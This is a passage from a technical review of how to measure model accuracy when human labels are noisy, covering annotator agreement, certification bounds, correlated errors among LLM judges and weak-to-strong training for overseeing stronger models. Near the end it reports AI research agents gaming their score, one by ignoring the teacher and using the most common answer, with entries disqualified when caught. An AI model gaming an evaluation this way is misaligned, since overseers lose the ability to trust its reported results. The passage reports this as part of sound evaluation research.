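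Even labels that annotators agree on contain some noise. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman assume that people always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with a kappa of 0.8, as many as 125 of those agreements could be due to chance. Two equally good models could then differ by up to 35 correct answers on the 900 items by chance.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, separated contested items from clear ones to see where a model's apparent advantage came from. One of their datasets, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and five people had labelled each item. The researchers took the most common answer from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released in 2024, and compared it with the people's majority answer. They measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects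 for chance much as kappa does but allows for more than two annotators:

| Items | Share of items | Between people | Model and people's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model has a slight lead overall, a large one on contested items and none on items where people are unanimous. Much of this pattern follows from how the researchers grouped the items. The second row contains only items that everyone agreed on, so no model could beat 1.00 there, and the last row contains items that people disagreed on, so agreement between people is low there. The comparison also favours the model because it is scored against the majority answer, which is less noisy than the individual answers used to measure agreement between people.

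The grouping does not explain why the model contradicted all five people on 11% of the unanimous items, or on 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, about one unanimous answer in a thousand is wrong, so most of these disagreements were probably the model's mistakes. This inference would be much weaker if the annotators' errors were correlated, as when five radiologists could all miss a tumour for the same reason.

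Elangovan and colleagues also showed that random labels can score well on items that people disagree about. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, their agreement is 0%, but a coin toss matches each of them half the time. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for items with different levels of human agreement.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

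Many researchers now use language models to label data, and they need a rule for deciding when a model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each annotator by how well it matches the rest of the group:

1. At least three people label the same sample of 50 to 100 items, and the model labels it too.
2. Researchers set one annotator aside. For each item, they work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
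3. They calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. These two figures are the *advantage probabilities*, and a tie counts towards both.
4. They use a paired t-test to check whether the model's advantage probability is significantly higher than the person's minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
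5. They repeat this for every annotator and apply a statistical correction that keeps the expected share of false wins to 5%.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some style of prompt. Results varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Because of the allowance, a model can pass against experts with an advantage probability nearly 0.2 below theirs, so a pass does not show that the model is more accurate, or even as close to the group as a person is.

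A model that is more accurate than the annotators does well on this test if the annotators' errors are independent. With yes-or-no labels and three annotators who are each 80% accurate, a perfect model's advantage probability is 99%, against 87% for the person set aside. But if the three annotators all make the same mistakes, on 25% of items, the perfect model's advantage probability is 75% and each annotator's is 100%. The perfect model then fails even with the most generous allowance, while a model that copied the annotators' mistakes would pass. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that predicts the annotators' majority vote achieves a perfect advantage probability, whether or not the majority is right.

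*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a related test with the same weakness. It replaces each annotator with the model in turn and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha changes significantly. If it does not, the model may be a reasonable substitute. Taken literally, this test could count against a model that is more accurate than the annotators, because greater accuracy can also change agreement. For example, replacing one of three independent annotators, each 80% accurate, with a perfect model raises average pairwise agreement from 68% to 76%. *AltRA-Test* (2026) avoids this problem by testing only whether a panel that includes the model agrees at least about as well as an all-human one. It also warns that the test cannot detect errors the model shares with the annotators, and that researchers should report human agreement alongside the result, because a pass means little if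 the humans hardly agree.

The result also depends on how researchers choose the model. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the alternative annotator test to the grading of students' written answers. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of the combinations tested passed. The first figure reflects the best combination for each criterion, so a school that picked one in advance could expect worse results.

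### Human scores as a diagnostic

Some researchers now measure how well people do on a benchmark to check the benchmark itself. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) did this for tests of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. It scored people and 13 models on the same samples from 16 datasets, using the datasets' existing labels. People averaged 77.6 and the best model 80.1. *HUME* argues for treating the human score as a diagnostic signal, not as an upper bound.

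Some of the models' largest leads were on tasks where people disagreed most. In sorting messages by emotion, the best model scored 87.1% and people scored 45.8%, but the annotators' kappa was only 0.39. One message, about having to find customers' dull jokes funny, could plausibly express sadness or anger. El Assadi and colleagues think the model was probably reproducing patterns in the dataset's labels rather than understanding emotions better than people. On Arabic sentiment, by contrast, the only annotator scored 95.0% and the best model scored 77.5%.

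The best model also beat people at ranking documents by relevance, 96.4 to 87.2, even though people agreed fairly well on that task, so low agreement does not explain every case where a model outscores people. The human scores are also rough estimates, because each task had only 20 to 50 items and one or two annotators, none with special training for it.

El Assadi and colleagues recommend publishing human agreement next to model scores, and improving or dropping datasets with kappa below 0.4. That threshold would work poorly for medical screening, where kappa can be low simply because the disease is rare. Following it could mean dropping a dataset whose labels are nearly all correct.

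## Comparing a model with humans when no answer key can be trusted

When a model disagrees with one annotator, their agreement score cannot show which of them is more accurate. If several annotators label the same cases, their rate of disagreement limits how accurate they can be on average, because two people who often disagree cannot both be right nearly all the time. With three judges, researchers can even calculate each one's accuracy, but every such method requires an assumption about how often the judges make the same mistakes.

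### A cap for people and a floor for the model

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) derives an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy, using only the labels and no true answers. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

The cap comes from how often annotators agree with one another. It assumes that annotators are *positively correlated*, which means that when one of them is right about a case, any other is at least as likely as usual to be right about it. Let aᵢ and aⱼ be the accuracies of two annotators. They agree whenever both are right, and under the assumption that happens on at least a share aᵢaⱼ of cases:

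P(i and j agree) ≥ aᵢaⱼ.

Averaging the right-hand side over all K² pairs of K annotators gives the square of their average accuracy. Therefore

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all K² pairs).

Those pairs include each annotator paired with themselves, and these self-pairs always agree, so the guaranteed cap is higher than it needs to be. Xu and colleagues also calculate a lower, approximate cap that leaves out the self-pairs. It is also guaranteed to hold if the annotators are all equally accurate. For example, if annotators are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of cases, so the approximate cap is √0.68, or about 82%.

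The floor comes from comparing the model with the annotators' combined label, such as their majority vote. Here the assumption is that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as to give any particular wrong one. On cases where the combined label is right, a model that matches it is right too. On cases where the combined label is wrong, a model that matches it is repeating a mistake, but by assumption the model gives the true answer at least as often as it does that. Adding the two together,

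P(model matches combined label) ≤ P(model is right).

An ordinary benchmark score, which measures agreement with a combined human label, is therefore a floor under the model's accuracy if the assumption holds.

Xu and colleagues applied both bounds to published results. The task in SNLI, as in MNLI, is to identify how two sentences are related. SST involves classifying the sentiment of a passage, with either two or five labels.

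| Dataset | Possible labels | Annotators per item | Guaranteed cap | Approximate cap | Best model's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.919 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 3 | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 3 | 0.790 | 0.660 | 0.591 |

On SNLI, the floor of the best model, SemBERT (2020), was above both caps. On SST-5, no model's floor reached either cap, so Xu and colleagues could not certify any of them. The models may still have been better than people, but three annotators choosing among five labels produce a noisy combined label that even an excellent model would often fail to match. Xu and colleagues recommend having more annotators than possible labels.

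A floor can also exceed a cap by chance, so Xu and colleagues calculate a confidence level for the result. They report 99.99% for SemBERT on SNLI, which has 10,000 test items, but only 62% for the best model on SST-2, which has 1,821. Both figures use the approximate cap. With SNLI's guaranteed cap of 0.904, the same formula gives about 70% for SemBERT.

To test the assumptions, Xu and colleagues needed a task with known answers. They generated pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes and asked ten online workers which colour or which shape was most common. The workers averaged 84% on colours and 54% on shapes. When one worker was right about a shape, another was right 59% of the time, slightly above the 54% average, as the cap requires. When the workers' combined answer about shapes was wrong, the weaker of two models gave the true answer 58% of the time, as the floor requires. But those models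 had learned from computer-generated pictures, so they had little chance to pick up the workers' habits. Models trained on SNLI learn from human labels, so they are more likely to repeat human mistakes.

Different kinds of shared error affect the bounds differently. When annotators share errors, they agree more and the cap rises. Suppose five radiologists make the same mistakes on 20% of scans and read the rest correctly. They always agree, so the cap is 100%, but a perfect model matches them on only 80% of scans. The method therefore does not certify the model as better than the radiologists, although it is. This is cautious, but it means the method cannot detect a model that finds tumours every radiologist misses.

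Errors that the model shares with the annotators are more dangerous because they can produce a false certificate. Suppose five radiologists read a set of scans. They all read the easy half correctly, but on the hard half each is right only 40% of the time, independently of the others. Each radiologist is therefore right on 70% of all scans, while the majority verdict is right on about 32% of the hard scans and 66% overall. A model that always reproduces the majority verdict has a floor of 100%, well above the guaranteed cap of 90%. The calculation would certify the model as better than the average radiologist when it is slightly worse.

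Even a correct certificate shows only that the model is more accurate than an average individual annotator. The best annotator or the majority vote may still be more accurate than the model. Xu and colleagues advise anyone using the method to collect a small number of true answers, where possible, to check the assumptions.

### Solving for three judges

If three judges make independent errors, researchers can calculate the accuracy of each from how often they agree. Suppose annotators A and B answer yes-or-no questions and agree with each other 68% of the time, and a model agrees with each of them 77% of the time. Define a judge's *edge* as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing has an edge of 0 and perfect accuracy an edge of 1. For two judges with independent errors,

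2 × agreement − 1 = (edge of one) × (edge of the other).

The three agreement rates therefore give three equations:

- A and B: 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36
- A and the model: 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54
- B and the model: 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54

Multiplying the two equations that contain the model and dividing by the third gives the square of the model's edge: 0.54 × 0.54 / 0.36 = 0.81. The model's edge is 0.9, so its accuracy is 95%. The same steps give A and B an edge of 0.6 each, or 80% accuracy. Accuracies of 20% for A and B and 5% for the model would fit the figures equally well, so researchers also have to assume that the judges do better than chance.

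This version treats each judge as equally accurate on positive and negative cases, but statisticians developed more general methods decades ago. Dawid and Skene (1979) guess the true answers from the judges' votes, use that guess to estimate each judge's error rates, use the error rates to improve the guess, and repeat until the estimates settle. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two tests are enough if researchers give both to two groups of patients with different rates of disease and each test is equally accurate in both groups. Medical researchers call this family of methods *latent class analysis* because the patient's true condition is a hidden, or latent, category. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews many versions of it.

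The basic methods fail when judges share blind spots. Suppose A and B are still each right 80% of the time, but now make most of their mistakes on the same cases and agree 90% of the time. The model is still right 95% of the time, independently of them, so it still agrees with each of them on 77% of cases. The calculation now gets the ranking backwards:

| Errors of A and B | A and B agree | Model agrees with each | Real accuracy: A, B, model | Calculated accuracy: A, B, model |
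|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 77% | 80%, 80%, 95% | 80%, 80%, 95% |
| Mostly shared | 90% | 77% | 80%, 80%, 95% | 95%, 95%, 80% |

If two radiologists overlook the same faint tumours and a model finds them, a calculation that treats the radiologists' agreement as evidence of their accuracy will attribute the disagreements to model error. Adding a third radiologist with the same training would probably make the result look more certain without making it more accurate. A scan or laboratory test that fails for different reasons than the radiologists do would help more.

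The second row's agreement rates fit more than two explanations. If the annotators are equally accurate and the model's errors are independent of theirs, the annotators' accuracy could be anywhere from 77% to 95%, with the model's accuracy falling from 100% to 80% as theirs rises. The labels would provide no evidence for one combination over another.

Later versions of latent class analysis allow for shared errors, but researchers have to choose a mathematical form for them. The FDA warns that different models can fit the data equally well and still give very different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite two studies that found this. The FDA advises reporting results under a range of models and assumptions.

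Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, show how wide such a range can be. Specialists who had each patient's medical information read EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, from confused or unresponsive emergency patients. Other specialists later read the same recordings without that information. If the original readings were perfect, the later readings had a specificity of 64%. If the original readings correctly identified only 90% of abnormal cases and 98% of normal ones, the later readings had a specificity of 81%. Both estimates assume that the two readings' errors are independent, given the patient's true condition. That is doubtful, since a recording that is hard to interpret could easily mislead both readers.

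### Models share errors too

Human experts may share blind spots, so researchers might add other AI models as judges. However, several studies from 2026 found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on the kind of question that SNLI asks. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. To measure how much nine votes were worth, he used a formula from survey statistics:

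effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If errors are independent, φ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. On 1,000 items from MNLI, φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it matched the human majority on 91% of items. With independent errors, the figure would have been 99.99%.

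The panel's majority vote was right on 72% of the MNLI items, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. On SNLI, the best single model scored 84.2% and the whole panel scored 77.7%, because weaker models with similar errors outvoted the best one.

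Larger panels do not solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave similar tasks to 32 models and again found about two effective votes. They also tested how well the votes reproduced the split among human annotators, such as 60% choosing one label and 30% another. The 32 models did about as well as a sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people, depending on the task. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes slightly raised the panel's accuracy.

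More accurate models can share an even larger part of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Five small open models, each used with two styles of prompt to make ten judges, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies made errors about as similar as those of three Google models. Shared errors can also mislead people who compare AI systems. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, counting every judge's vote as separate evidence made one system look significantly better, while a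 test that counted each item once did not.

All of these studies count a disagreement with the reference label as an error, so mistakes in the labels can look like errors that the models share. Suppose three judges are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, but 4% of the reference labels for a yes-or-no task are wrong. Each judge would score about 91%, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.40, because all three would usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled items. As judges become more accurate, label mistakes account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Some of the errors that leading models seem to share could therefore be correct answers to mislabelled items.

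Hossain and colleagues tested how label errors affect their results by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random. The correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, but they ran this test on the small open models, which make so many mistakes that a few bad labels matter little. In Kohli's study, the pattern of errors suggests a real shared tendency among the models. About half of the wrong answers on the items that all nine models missed were "contradiction", although that was the majority label for only about a sixth of all items.

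### What checking against people revealed

If models share errors, their agreement with one another is weak evidence that they are right. In *NepPlural*, for example, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) studied the attitudes behind YouTube comments about migration from Nepal, such as whether the writer favoured leaving the country and what motivated them. Three native speakers labelled 300 comments, as did GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, with an average kappa of 0.72 against 0.55.

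The native speakers judged that 39% of the comments expressed no attitude to migration. One asked the channel to make a video about corruption in a public body. The models had assigned attitudes to all of these comments because their instructions required a label for every one. Their average F1 against the human labels was about 0.5. When Nyachhyon and colleagues let the models answer "no attitude", their scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.86 on comments where two native speakers agreed. The third native speaker averaged 0.75 on the same comments.

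All three models made the mistake mostly because of the instructions they shared, so comparing them with one another would not have exposed it. A few errors remained after the change. For example, all three still read a question about how much one can save abroad as support for migration, while the native speakers saw no stance in it.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models with Jev, a model that outputs only the probability of each permitted answer. All four graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On all seven sets of texts graded on a scale, the models agreed with one another more than with human raters. The gap was large for essays by people learning English, where a version of kappa for ordered grades averaged 0.38 between models and 0.18 between models and people.

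The models were too harsh by the human raters' standards. People gave one of the top two grades in 36% of their essay ratings, while none of these models did so more than about 4% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria that the models received. If so, the models may have applied the criteria faithfully and still given different grades from the ones the criteria were meant to produce. Models need not be this harsh, since Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, matched the human essay grades exactly 51% of the time in one configuration, about as often as an individual rater did.

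Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at the cases where Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label. The three language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. But of the 72 cases with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62. Many of these "errors" may therefore be on questions where reasonable people differ.

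Human labels are a poor check on a model when people barely agree with each other. In Mao (2026), *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, two professional annotators and several models judged whether later astronomy papers had answered 90 research questions. Two leading models agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.60, while the two annotators' kappa was 0.17. The models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Mao concludes that the categories were unreliable. With so little human agreement, the human labels could not show whether the models applied the categories well or misread them in the same way.

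### Finding errors through contradictions

Researchers can detect some mistakes without human labels, because if a model gives two answers that cannot both be right, at least one is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this idea for tasks where people cannot reliably judge the answers. They wrote rules that any correct set of answers must follow and searched for cases where a model broke them. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules of chess. OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. A model making bail decisions granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's criminal record.

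Consistency checks give a minimum error rate. Suppose a model labels two versions of each scan, which differ only in a way that should not affect the diagnosis, and gives different labels for 10% of the pairs. At least one label in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 5% of all its labels are wrong. The true error rate could be far higher, because the check misses cases where the model gives both versions the same wrong label. A model that labels every scan normal would show no inconsistencies.

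The rules must also be chosen carefully. Turning a photograph of a skin growth upside down should not change the diagnosis, but mirroring a chest X-ray makes the heart appear on the wrong side, which can be a sign of a real condition. A change in the model's answer may then be correct.

Paleka and colleagues (2025) later made the checks more quantitative in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* by measuring how much money a trader could make from a forecaster's contradictions. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, the trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a sure profit of at least 20 cents. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate once the results were known. That supports using consistency as an early indicator of accuracy when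 the answers will arrive years later, though a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong.

A failed check is a reason to distrust the model's verdict on a disputed scan. Passing is weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because a model that relies on the hospital's label in the corner of the image could give the same wrong answer to every version of the scan that includes the label.

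### How many trusted labels a judge can save

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate how accurate the judges are and which errors they share. Trusted labels are often expensive, especially if each one requires a biopsy or years of follow-up, so researchers supplement them with grades from cheap judges. Suppose a model answers 100,000 questions. A cheap judge grades every answer, and experts who know the true answers grade a random 1,000. The difference between the judge's and the experts' grades on those 1,000 shows how lenient or harsh the judge is, and researchers can use it to correct the judge's average grade for all 100,000.

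The more closely the judge's grades track the true ones, the fewer trusted labels researchers need. If the correlation between the two sets of grades is ρ and the judge can grade as many answers as needed, researchers using the best correction of this kind need 1 − ρ² times as many trusted labels as they would without the judge. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 19% as many.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this saving is limited when the judge is no better than the model it grades. According to Kohli's summary, no method of correcting such a judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

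Suppose a model and a judge each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and the judge marks the model's answer wrong whenever its own answer differs. At best, the judge catches all of the model's mistakes, which make up 10% of the answers. The judge's own mistakes, on another 10% of the questions, must then fall where the model was right, so half of the answers it rejects are correct. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the model's actual correctness, ρ², is 0.44, and researchers still need 56% of the trusted labels they would need without the judge, or 556 instead of 1,000. If the model and judge are each right with probability p, this share is 1/(2p), which approaches one half as both become more accurate but never falls below it.

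Most judges of the same accuracy save fewer ground-truth labels. A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the model approves every answer and saves none. The same limit applies to human judges. Once a model is more accurate than the radiologists who check it, their readings can at best halve the number of biopsies or follow-up results that researchers need to measure its accuracy.

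## Models trained to agree with less accurate teachers

Developers also use labels to train models, adjusting a model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Agreement is then the training target as well as the measure. A student model that matched every label would copy all of its teacher's mistakes, so to be more accurate than the teacher, it has to disagree with some of the labels it learned from.

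### The weak-to-strong experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how often this happens. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could train models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the person, on tasks with known answers:

1. They trained a small model on true answers and had it label new cases. This model is the *weak supervisor*, or teacher.
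2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on true answers, to find out how well the student could have done. This copy's score is the ceiling.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

In one experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that classified 56.6% of photographs correctly. A stronger network scored 74.9% after training on true labels and 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore recovered (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels.

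The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
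| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size | Using a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, rarely above 20% | First training the student on the replies without the ratings: 10 to 20 points more |

The confidence method trains the student on a blend of the teacher's label and the student's own current prediction, which reduces the penalty for confident disagreement with the teacher. None of the changes worked on every task. The poor result on chatbot replies matters because developers train chatbots with models that predict human preferences.

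### Which mistakes a student copies

Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has learned much of what it needs from its earlier training, so the labels mainly show it which task to perform. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compares that earlier training to a prior belief that favours the truth, even though the labels fit the teacher's habits better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations from theoretical work, including penalties that keep the student simple and stopping training before the student learns the teacher's errors.

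How much a student improves on its teacher depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels as well as the number. Burns and colleagues trained students on sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. When the teacher used only some of the student's own features, the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly and hardly improved on it. When the researchers flipped labels at random instead, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

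Suppose a radiologist mislabels a random 20% of scans. The most common label for each kind of scan is still correct, so a model that learns those labels can be right every time while agreeing with the radiologist on only 80% of scans. But if the radiologist labels every faint tumour as normal, the most common label for a faint tumour is wrong, and training on more of the radiologist's labels reinforces the error.

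In the main experiments, students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its teacher more often than the teacher was right. On a yes-or-no task, the formula for agreement with overlapping errors implies that in such cases the teacher also made more than half of the student's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen every label once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires true answers.

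Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. With the confidence method, a few students matched the true answers, which they had never seen, more often than they matched their teachers' labels.

Burns and colleagues warn that these results may overstate how well models would learn from human teachers. Language models learn from human writing, so they may predict human mistakes much more easily than those of a small model. The GPT-4 models had also probably already been trained on text about many of the tasks. The AlexNet experiment avoids this second problem because the student had not previously trained on any labelled images.

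### Replications and limits

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models and found that the student recovered part of the gap on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. None of its changes to the training helped consistently, though the confidence method did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is weak evidence that it helps.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports similar results for 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The small teachers, which had already trained on each task, averaged 79.2% accuracy. The students averaged 75.1% at first, less than their teachers, but 82.5% after training on the teachers' answers. Copies of the students that trained on the true answers averaged 86.3%.

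Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the teacher's. This held after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy, although the correlation weakened from 0.85 to 0.35 in absolute value. When the teacher was wrong but a copy of the student trained on true answers was right, the student was right 72% of the time, apparently by using what it had already learned. When the teacher was right but the copy was wrong, the student was right 42% of the time, so it had also learned something new from the teacher.

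A student can also end up worse than its teacher. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained teachers on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs corrupted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than the teacher. Their remedy combines several teachers and learns how much weight to give each. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without using true labels. However, the student starts with the cases on which all the teachers agree, so it could begin by learning mistakes they share.

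Other remedies also try to limit what the student learns from bad labels. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) retrain the student on the cases where it is most confident. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to estimate which of the teacher's labels are correct.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theoretical analysis that, for this training to work, the teacher must be fairly accurate and its stated confidence must match how often it is right. In the mathematical setting of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on weak labels does not generally learn the true answers, however much data it has.

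In 2026, AI agents found methods that recovered much more of the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a task of choosing the better chatbot reply, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, they saw no significant improvement.

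The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, so the true answers guided their search even though the students never trained on them. Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. One ignored the teacher and relied on the most common answer to a mathematics question, which was usually right. The researchers disqualified such entries when they caught them. No such score would be available to guide the search with human teachers and questions nobody can check.

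Another approach uses no teacher. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labels the data itself and the procedure resolves any contradictions. The model then trains on part of the data, relabels the rest and repeats the process. As with consistency checks, the answers can be consistent with each other and still wrong. EleutherAI, which also retrained students on their own labels, warns that many rounds could lead a model to whatever pattern it learns most easily, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task.

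### When disagreement measures improvement

If students improve by not copying mistakes, their disagreement with the teacher might show how much they have improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result of this kind for tasks where the answer is a number. When error and disagreement are both average squared differences,

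student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

For example, suppose a radiologist scores the severity of a disease. Her scores are 0.39 too high on average, but they run 0.22 above that average in the morning and 0.22 below it in the afternoon. If she reads half of the scans at each time of day, her average squared error is 0.39² + 0.22², or about 0.20. A student that sees the scans but not the time matches her best by learning the average of her morning and afternoon scores. It differs from her by 0.22 on every scan, so their average squared disagreement is about 0.05. It also copies her constant excess of 0.39, so its average squared error is about 0.15.

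The proof requires three conditions:

- Of all the functions the student could learn, it learns the one closest to the teacher's labels.
- Those functions form a *convex* set, which means that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds when developers train only the last, linear layer of a network.
- The true function is in the set.

The teacher, the student and the truth can be treated as three points, with error as squared distance. The student is the point in the convex set closest to the teacher. A small step from the student towards the truth stays inside the set, so it cannot bring the student closer to the teacher. The angle at the student is therefore at least a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from teacher to student and from student to truth, which is the inequality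 above.

Without the third condition, the same disagreement can mean that the student is worse. Suppose the radiologist's scores are all correct, and she raises or lowers them by 0.22 because of an illness recorded in patient notes that the student does not see. The student again learns the average and disagrees with her by 0.05, but this time her error is 0 and the student's is 0.05.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that no amount of unlabelled data can tell such situations apart. In their example, the cases, the teacher's labels and the student's answers are identical in two possible worlds, and only the true answers differ:

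| | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 3.25 | 1 | 4.25 |
| Second world | 11.25 | 1 | 8.25 |

In experiments by Charikar and colleagues, the student's improvement over the teacher was usually close to its disagreement with the teacher. But when they swapped the models so that the better one was the teacher, the disagreement measured how much worse the student was. The same happened when both models had little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned less useful features than the smaller one.

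The conditions also hold only approximately in practice. On one dataset about how well molecules dissolve, the teacher's error minus the disagreement was −0.89 for one pair of models. That can't be an upper limit on the student's squared error, which is never negative and was actually 1.39. Charikar and colleagues' more general theorem adds terms for limited data and for a true function slightly outside the student's set. They conclude that these terms were too large to ignore here.

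The result does not hold for the number of wrong answers on yes-or-no questions. If a teacher is wrong on 20% of cases and the student disagrees with it on 5%, the student is wrong on 15% if every disagreement corrects a mistake, and on 25% if every disagreement adds one. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, a common training measure for classification. But cross-entropy scores the probabilities a model assigns, so a guarantee about it does not determine how many answers are wrong.

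### Reporting the truth or predicting the human answer

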